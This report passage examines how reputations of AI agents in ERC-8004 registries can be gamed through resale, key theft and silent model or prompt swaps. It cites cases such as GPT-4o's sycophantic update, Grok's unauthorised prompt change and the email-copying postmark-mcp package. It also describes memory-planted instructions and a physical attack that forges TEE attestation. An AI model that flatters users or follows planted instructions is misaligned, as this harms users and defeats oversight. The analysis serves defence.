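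Meta's announcement called the ranked version experimental, but AI researchers soon pointed out that it wasn't the model people were downloading. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard, compared with the second place Meta had advertised. As with Tallyman's ratings after a swap, the votes were real but were for a different system. Some developers may have chosen the model because of the rank, but there is no count of how many.

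On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users shared examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky conduct.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in the company's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. If users had rated GPT-4o as clients rate agents in a registry, its average rating might have gone up after the change. Ratings can miss a decline because clients are slow to leave them, and also because clients may like behaviour that is bad for them.

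xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong twice that year because of changes outside the model. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish the prompts and tighten its reviews. This case is partly a hijack, since by xAI's account the company had not approved the change.

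In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI traced the posts to an update to the software around the language model, not to the model itself. The update had introduced old instructions and was active for 16 hours. A test that checked only which model was running would therefore have been little use, though anyone reading Grok's replies could see the problem.

A tool that an agent uses can also change while the agent's identity stays the same. The postmark-mcp package was a program that let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer, who was not affiliated with Postmark, published a series of harmless versions. In September 2025, a new version added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Koi Security, a software security company, reported the change later that month, when the package was getting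 about 1,500 downloads a week.

An agent that used the new version kept its name, owner, model and prompt, and its emails still arrived. Its clients had no sign that a stranger was getting copies, and its operator may not have known either.

Some operators start again without a sale or a new name. The Hacker News describes three browser extensions, including Urban VPN Proxy, that disappeared from the Chrome store because they had collected people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. After researchers exposed the collection in December 2025, the developer released harmless versions in January, and the extensions returned under the same names. A new user who checked the current version would find nothing wrong, but would learn little about what the developer might do in the next update.

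### How long the changes went unnoticed

The table compares the cases whose dates are known. The last column shows how long it took for somebody to disclose or stop the problem, counted from its start for a theft or a silent change, and from the first harmful update for a sale.

| Route | Case | AI system? | Who noticed or disclosed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The Great Suspender | No | Users | About four months until removal from Chrome |
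| Sale | QuickLens | No | Security researchers | Six weeks at most until the public report |
| Sale | Essential Plugin | No | Security researchers | Eight months, but about two days once in use |
| Free handover | pypiserver | No | Former maintainer | Less than a day |
| Exposed keys | Moltbook | Yes | Security researchers | Start unknown; fixed about three hours after the first message |
| Hijack | aixbt | Yes | Maintainer | Less than a day |
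| Stolen key | METR | Yes | METR | About three weeks |
| Silent change | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | AI researchers | A few days |
| Silent change | GPT-4o | Yes | Users | Three days until withdrawal began |
| Silent change | Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Users | 16 hours |
| Silent change | postmark-mcp | Tool for agents | Security company | Less than a month |

The route seems to matter less than whether anyone could see the effects. Essential Plugin's backdoor was inactive for 240 days, and nobody raised a public alarm. Once the attacker used it, WordPress.org closed the listings within about two days. No store acted on the change of owner alone in any of the three sales in the table, although the Great Suspender's users were suspicious of the new maintainer from the start.

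Clients of a small agent like Tallyman should probably expect longer delays than those in the table. Grok posts its replies in public, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when GPT-4o changed, so thousands of them could compare examples within hours. Tallyman's clients work separately and see only their own invoices, so each might blame a missed overcharge on bad luck.

They are also too short because a case enters the table only after somebody has noticed it. Suppose 100 people buy reputable names and misuse them. Twenty are careless and are always caught within a week. The other 80 are careful, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ever being caught. Journalists could then report 28 cases, of which 20, or 71 per cent, would involve careless buyers, although only 20 per cent of all the buyers were careless. The 72 careful buyers who were never caught would be missing from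 the table.

One confirmed case is enough to prove that a method works. The plugin sales prove it for buying a trusted name, aixbt for stealing control (if its maintainer is right about the cause), and postmark-mcp for a deliberate change by the same developer. With Llama 4, a company advertised a rank that its released model had not earned. The evidence here for the sale of a rated AI agent is still only an analogy with the plugin sales, though a close one, because in both cases the buyer acquires a name that people already trust.

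Such reports can't show how often this happens, however many there are. Measuring that would require a list of all sales, including harmless ones like koa-router's, and a list of all changes that operators made without telling anyone. A marketplace such as Flippa could in principle list the sales it handles, and researchers could check what each buyer did over the following two years.

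## Ways to tie a reputation to the system and the people that earned it

In most of these cases, clients kept trusting an old name because nothing tied its record to particular software or to a person they could sue. The most direct way to tie a record to software is to file each rating under the exact configuration that earned it.

### Ratings for each version

An AI developer on Ethereum's discussion forum objected that an agent's signature under ERC-8004 does not include the language model. Another contributor to the thread, who wrote a royalty standard for NFTs, complained that people were in effect rating prompts, which might not give the same results after a sale.

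Versioned reputation responds to both complaints by attaching ratings to a hash of the configuration as well as to the identifier. In the earlier symbols, with T added for tools and settings, the hash is

h = H(M, Σ, P, T)

Each rating of Tallyman is then stored under the pair (4127, h), so the importer can look up the record of the version now on offer.

Suppose Tallyman's prompt contains the sentence "Flag any charge above the contract price", and Ines changes "any" to "every". The answers will probably be the same, but the hash changes completely. The 1,900 ratings stay under the old hash and the new version starts with none, just as it would if she had replaced the model. The size of an edit doesn't predict its effect either, since changing "never approve" to "rarely approve" also takes one word.

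Memory is even harder to handle, because Tallyman adds notes on suppliers as it works. If the hash covered those notes, the record would reset after almost every job. If the hash left them out, an attacker could plant instructions in the notes without changing the hash. A designer could hash the fixed parts and keep a separate dated log of changes to the memory.

The deployed registry could already support a crude version of this. A client could enter the hash as one of a rating's two free-form tags, and a program could then look up the average rating under that tag. Documentation for Ethereum's contracts also suggests putting model and version details in the file that accompanies a rating. Both methods require the client to know what the agent was running.

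Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the home page of a draft specification, shows a version number in the agent's name, as in v1.0.0.payments.example.com. The specification also ties the name to a web domain and includes a public log. Tying a reputation to a version number avoids resetting it after trivial edits, but the people who release the software normally decide when the number goes up.

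Resets also help an operator with a bad record, who could edit one word and start over without it. A marketplace would therefore have to show earlier versions' ratings next to the current version's.

It could also let part of a good record carry over after a retest. Say a marketplace runs the old and new versions of Tallyman on the same 200 invoices with known answers. The old version gets 192 right and the new one 190. They disagree on six invoices, of which the old version gets four right and the new one two. The estimated drop is one percentage point, give or take about 2.4 points. If the average of 96 means that Tallyman got 96 per cent of its 1,900 jobs right, the best estimate for the new version is 95 per cent, with a squared standard error of

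0.96 × 0.04 / 1,900 + 0.0299 / 200 ≈ 0.00017

The first term is the uncertainty in the old record. In the second term, 0.0299 is the variance of the difference between the two versions on a single invoice. The result is about as precise as 280 ratings of the new version's own work. The test alone would have supplied 200 of those, so the 1,900 ratings in the old record add the equivalent of about 80.

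If the versions had disagreed on 14 invoices and still finished with 192 and 190, the same calculation would give only about 130, and the marketplace would do better to drop the old ratings and rely on the test. So old ratings are worth carrying over only when the two versions agree on nearly every job. Someone other than Ines also has to run the test, and the old version has to still be available, which it may not be if the vendor has retired the model.

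The hash can cover only what the person computing it can access. Ines can hash her prompts, but if she rents the model, its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) are on the provider's machines. She can record only the product name, so the hash would stay the same if the provider updated the model. The provider could sign a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them, but clients would have to trust that it was using those weights to answer their requests.

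As with Ferrão's public log, a dishonest operator could declare the old hash and run something else. Versioned ratings also don't prevent resale or theft, since a buyer or thief who keeps the configuration keeps the record.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Attestation replaces the operator's word with a signed report from a chip. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the computer's administrator cannot normally read or change. If Ines ran Tallyman in one, a client could check it in six steps:

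1. As the TEE starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software that it loads and adds the result to a running total: new total = H(old total, hash of the next piece). The final total is the measurement, and it changes if any piece changes.
2. The software creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the secret one there.
3. The client sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
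4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the software's public key. The manufacturer has certified the signing key.
5. The client checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the one under which the agent earned its ratings.
6. The client encrypts the invoice so that only the software in the report can open it.

The fifth step requires versioned ratings, because a valid report on today's software is of little use to a client who doesn't know which software ran before. The measurement doesn't have to reveal Ines's prompts, since the importer only needs to know that they haven't changed.

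If Tallyman runs an open-weight model on a graphics processor, that processor has to supply its own attestation report, and the measured software can hash the weights as it loads them. If Tallyman rents its model, Ines's report covers the prompts and tools but not the model, so the provider would have to offer attestation too. No report covers instructions that arrive later, such as those in an invoice.

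Attestation doesn't slow a model down much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that running Llama 2 models inside Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs) reduced throughput by less than 10 per cent and increased delay by less than 20 per cent. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent, and the loss shrank as workloads grew.

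Developers at Sparsity, a company that works with TEEs, wrote on Ethereum's forum that checking the report on a blockchain can easily exceed a transaction's computation limit. They recommended checking reports in batches off the blockchain, but then a contract has to trust whoever does the checking.

The main weakness is physical access. *TEE.fail* (2025) described how someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between the processor and its memory and recover the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could produce a valid report for software that never ran in a TEE. This matters here because the attacker the importer fears may own the computer.

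Renting the machine from a large cloud company would put it out of Ines's reach, if clients could verify where it was. The programme of *TEE.salon @ Buenos Aires 6th Edition (11/18/2025)* includes a talk titled "Attestations Are Not Enough" and another on the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a joint effort to establish where TEE hardware comes from and to prevent "phantom" TEEs.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The operator or model provider first publishes a commitment c, which fixes the weights W without revealing them. For each input x and reply y, a computer then produces a proof that

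y = f(W, x), for the weights fixed by c

where f is the model's computation. The client can check the proof without seeing W. A TEE report covers a machine and the software it loaded, while this proof covers a single answer. An operator who sent one job in ten to a cheaper model could not produce valid proofs for those jobs. The proof doesn't cover what Tallyman's other software did with the answer afterwards.

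The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An earlier system, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), needed almost 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, proofs for Tallyman's 1,900 jobs would take nearly 20 days of continuous computing. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide published in September by the blockchain company Alchemy, still ranks this method as both the most expensive and the most reliable.

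### The Validation Registry and whether it exists

ERC-8004's third registry is meant to hold evidence of this kind. The agent's owner or operator files a request that names a validator and links to a job's inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a number from 0 to 100 and can add a tag and a link to its evidence. It can reply again later, for instance to replace a provisional result with a final one.

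The validator might check an attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof, or it might rerun the job and forfeit a stake if it lies about the result. Rerunning works well for tasks with one right answer, such as a sum, but poorly for free text. Cai and colleagues found that commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the same model run elsewhere.

In the draft that Ethereum hosts, the contract stores the time of each validator's latest reply, so a program could check Tallyman's validations and ignore those from before a sale. It cannot do this with ratings. However, the built-in average has no date filter, and the results are tied to the agent's number, so a buyer gets them with the token.

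The bigger flaw is that the owner chooses both the jobs and the validator. Ines could submit only invoices that Tallyman had handled well, or name a validator that she had paid. A single validator could take a bribe or collude with the agent, so *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension, would let a network of independent validators do the job instead. That would make each result more trustworthy, but Ines could still submit only Tallyman's best work unless a marketplace picked the jobs at random.

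The official Validation Registry was still not running on any main network in September 2026. In November 2025, Ethereum's contract documentation listed its addresses on three test networks. According to a copy of the documentation from April 2026, developers were still revising this part of the standard with TEE specialists. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation contracts. Singh reports that the developers withdrew the Validation Registry to rework it, and that the other two registries now run on more than 20 networks.

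The absence that Xiong and colleagues noted in May therefore lasted at least another four months. The code is public, so anyone can run an unofficial copy. According to Singh, teams that need validation now go through particular companies, such as EigenCloud. *Oyster CVM + ERC-8004 Validation Registry Integration* describes another company's design, in which an agent inside a TEE publishes evidence so that other agents can use its results without repeating the work.

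### Finding out who stands behind an agent

Even perfect evidence about an agent's software does not identify anyone the importer could sue. A marketplace could check every owner's identity and repeat the check when an agent changes owners.

In the earlier example, honest work was worth $4,800 to Ines, and an anonymous cheat could offer her up to $800 more. A cheat who had to pass an identity check would risk the same $3,000 in lawsuits as Ines and could offer only $2,600, which she would refuse. But people lend out their names, and if the cheat could pay a front man less than $800 to pass the check and take the blame, the cheat could outbid honest work again. A check on Aalto Accounts Ltd would also miss a sale of the company's shares unless the marketplace asked who controlled the company.

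Several groups want to make such information standard. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, is joining a project to build a lasting record of who stands behind each agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of a system, such as one chat session. People dealing with an instance could look up its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

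Unlike number 4127, such an ID could change when the model does. But in the version Chan and colleagues explore, the company that deploys the system would attach the ID, so a dishonest company could choose not to record a model swap. They think IDs are most clearly worthwhile where AI systems can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions.

### Permission with limits

A mandate reduces how much the importer has to rely on Tallyman's reputation. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Brickken, defines mandates for agents that handle regulated assets on a blockchain. In the draft, the principal is the party whose assets the agent handles. For Tallyman that would be the importer, so the standard doesn't identify Ines or anyone who buys from her.

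An independent checker confirms the importer's legal identity. The importer then signs a mandate that states the agent's address, the asset, the permitted actions, start and end dates, and two spending limits. Suppose Tallyman pays the invoices it approves, and the mandate allows 500 tokenised dollars per payment and 6,000 in total over 90 days. If a thief takes the wallet key after Tallyman has spent 4,500, the importer can lose at most 1,500, in at least three payments. Extending the mandate doesn't reset the total already spent.

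The registry's operator assigns the role of enforcer. An enforcer can freeze an agent, which halts the mandates of all its clients at once, but cannot revoke a mandate. Only the client or someone the client has approved can do that, because Rossi and colleagues wanted to keep a registry operator from permanently cancelling other people's arrangements.

The current text ties a mandate to the agent's address. If Ines transfers the token and the buyer sets up a new wallet, that wallet has no mandate, and the importer has to decide again whether to trust Tallyman. But Ines can keep spending from her old wallet until its mandate expires or the importer revokes it, because the standard doesn't check who owns the agent. If she hands over the wallet's key instead, the buyer also gets the mandate.

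In an earlier design that the developers described on Ethereum's forum, mandates followed the agent's number, so a firm could change the company that held its keys without losing its history. Anyone who bought the token would presumably have received the mandates along with the ratings.

A mandate has no field for the model. Its field for a reference to outside documents could hold a configuration hash, but the standard forbids contracts from relying on that field when they allow or block a payment. The client's eligibility is checked only when a mandate begins or is extended, since a faulty checker could otherwise halt every payment. Rossi and colleagues therefore recommend short mandates for assets that have no checks of their own. Short mandates would also give the importer regular chances to retest Tallyman.

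Other drafts go further. An Internet-Draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) makes permission time-limited and non-transferable. It cites a system in which a person issues the agent a new credential with a spending limit before each cycle of work. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), written by a developer of a rival draft, describes ERC-8273, which requires a separate attestation for each operation and ends the permission when the transaction ends. If that attestation covered the model, swapping the model could block the agent's next action.

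According to the discussion below the map, some Ethereum accounts check a whole batch of operations before carrying out the first. If an early operation freezes a mandate, a later one can still go through unless the account checks again at payment.

### What identity checks cost the honest

Checks on the people behind agents make the agents easier to trace, for good and bad purposes. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that an agent's number, its wallet and an optional identifier in its registration file together form a fingerprint that links its activities across systems. Defences against fake reviews make this problem worse because they require recognisable reviewers. A competitor could learn from Tallyman's ratings which firms were having their suppliers' invoices checked.

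The proposed answer is a credential that proves one fact without revealing anything else. In the paper's example, someone proves that their government-certified birthdate meets a requirement without disclosing the date. Ines could prove that she had passed an identity check without giving her name. After a loss, the importer would still need the name, so somebody would have to keep it and decide when to release it.

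Checks also make it harder for newcomers to enter. Gong notes that in conventional finance, a software agent cannot become a counterparty until somebody opens an account, passes identity and money-laundering checks, and settles who is liable. Blockchain finance lets software trade from an address without these steps. This makes experiments much easier, though Gong does not regard it as safer.

The cost of identity checks would fall mostly on small sellers. A $20 check would cost about 0.5% of Tallyman's $3,800 in past income, but almost 30 times the $0.70 that the median agent on Base had recorded. A marketplace could let unverified agents do low-priced work and require a named owner above a set amount. That limit would have to apply to the total at risk across all clients, or a cheat could stay under it by taking many small jobs.

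### Successors with permission

An honest owner whose vendor retires a model needs a way to keep the agent's name. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the lasting agent as its identity record, its memory and its "body", by which they mean code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the software that runs it, the computer and the chat account as replaceable. The same agent continues after a move if six conditions hold:

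- **Identity:** the record and its history carry over, and any update follows declared rules.
- **Memory:** it continues from the recorded past and does not silently reset.
- **Body:** the version stays the same unless someone has separately approved a change.
- **Authority:** at most one cooperating copy may act as the agent.
- **Capability:** any abilities gained or lost in the move are visible.
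- **Self-description:** the name of a new model or machine does not replace the agent's own.

Zhao and Zhao's case depends largely on the fourth condition. Two copies of Tallyman on two servers could have the same number, notes and answers, so no test of memory or behaviour could show which was entitled to continue. Somebody has to choose the successor, and the system has to record the choice. They add that users depend less on one provider when their agents can move between models.

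When an agent moves to a new machine, the old copy stops taking work and the system raises a counter. The system saves the agent's state, checks the copy on the new machine and activates it under the higher number. Cooperating software then refuses any action that carries an old number.

Zhao and Zhao tried this with an agent that was already in use. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, its memory and 22 old task numbers. In a supervised test, five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another run, they killed the program partway through a task. The system recovered the task from its saved state and rejected a reply that carried the old attempt's code.

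The tasks were simple sums, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaved the same way on each model. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that its behavior might differ between models.

The difficulty for clients is that Zhao and Zhao leave permission to trusted custodians, and Tallyman's custodian is Ines. If she approved a cheaper model, the succession would be valid even if she told no one and the work got worse. A buyer who became the custodian could presumably do the same. Permission determines which copy counts as Tallyman, but not whether that copy deserves an average of 96. It would be better for the owner to approve and announce the successor, and for an outside tester then to decide how many of the old ratings carry over.

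The counter also gives limited protection against theft, because services such as Slack don't check it. A stolen copy with working credentials can still act until someone cancels those credentials.

### One record for each job

Each of these remedies establishes a different fact, and the results can look alike in a registry. One entry might show that an agent had permission, another that a proof was valid. A contributor to Ethereum's forum therefore suggests that each validation should refer to one hash of nine items:

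H(principal, agent, delegation, code measurement, policy, input, output, chain, nonce)

The delegation item points to the permission the agent was using, and the nonce is a number used only once. If clients attached their ratings to the same hash, the importer could tell which ratings Tallyman had earned with its present software and under its present principal. The code measurement would not cover a rented model unless the provider attested to that model.

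The table compares these remedies with those from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Resale | Silent change | Key hijack | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned ratings | Open if the buyer keeps the configuration | Shows only declared changes | Open | Trivial edits reset the record |
| Hardware attestation | Open | Strong if it covers the model | Exposes altered software, but not a new controller | Special hardware; physical attacks |
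| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Open | Strong for the model, but not for tools | Exposes a different model | Minutes per proof for larger models |
| Validation Registry | Results pass to the buyer | Depends on the validator and choice of jobs | Open | Not officially on main networks by September 2026 |
| Identity checks on owners | Strong if repeated at each sale, except against front men | Open, but clients know whom to sue | Help the owner prove a claim | Less privacy; harder entry |
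| Mandates | A new wallet needs a new mandate, but a sold key does not | Limit the loss | Limit the loss and allow a freeze | Clients must set and renew them |
| Authorised succession | Open if the buyer becomes custodian | Open if the owner approves a worse model | Blocks old copies only where software cooperates | Needs a trusted custodian |
| Soulbound tokens and capped transfers | Block open sales, but not sales of keys | Open | Make recovery harder | Hinder honest transfers |
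| Stakes | Deter cheats if large enough and the buyer must post one | Little effect | Open, since the thief risks the owner's money | Tie up money; can lower quality |
| More weight on recent ratings | Cuts the gain from stripping a name | Cuts the gain if quality falls sharply | Shortens the benefit of the old score | Noisier scores |
| Black-box tests | Open | Catch many swaps, but miss close relatives | Catch a thief only if the software differs | False alarms; costly for agents |
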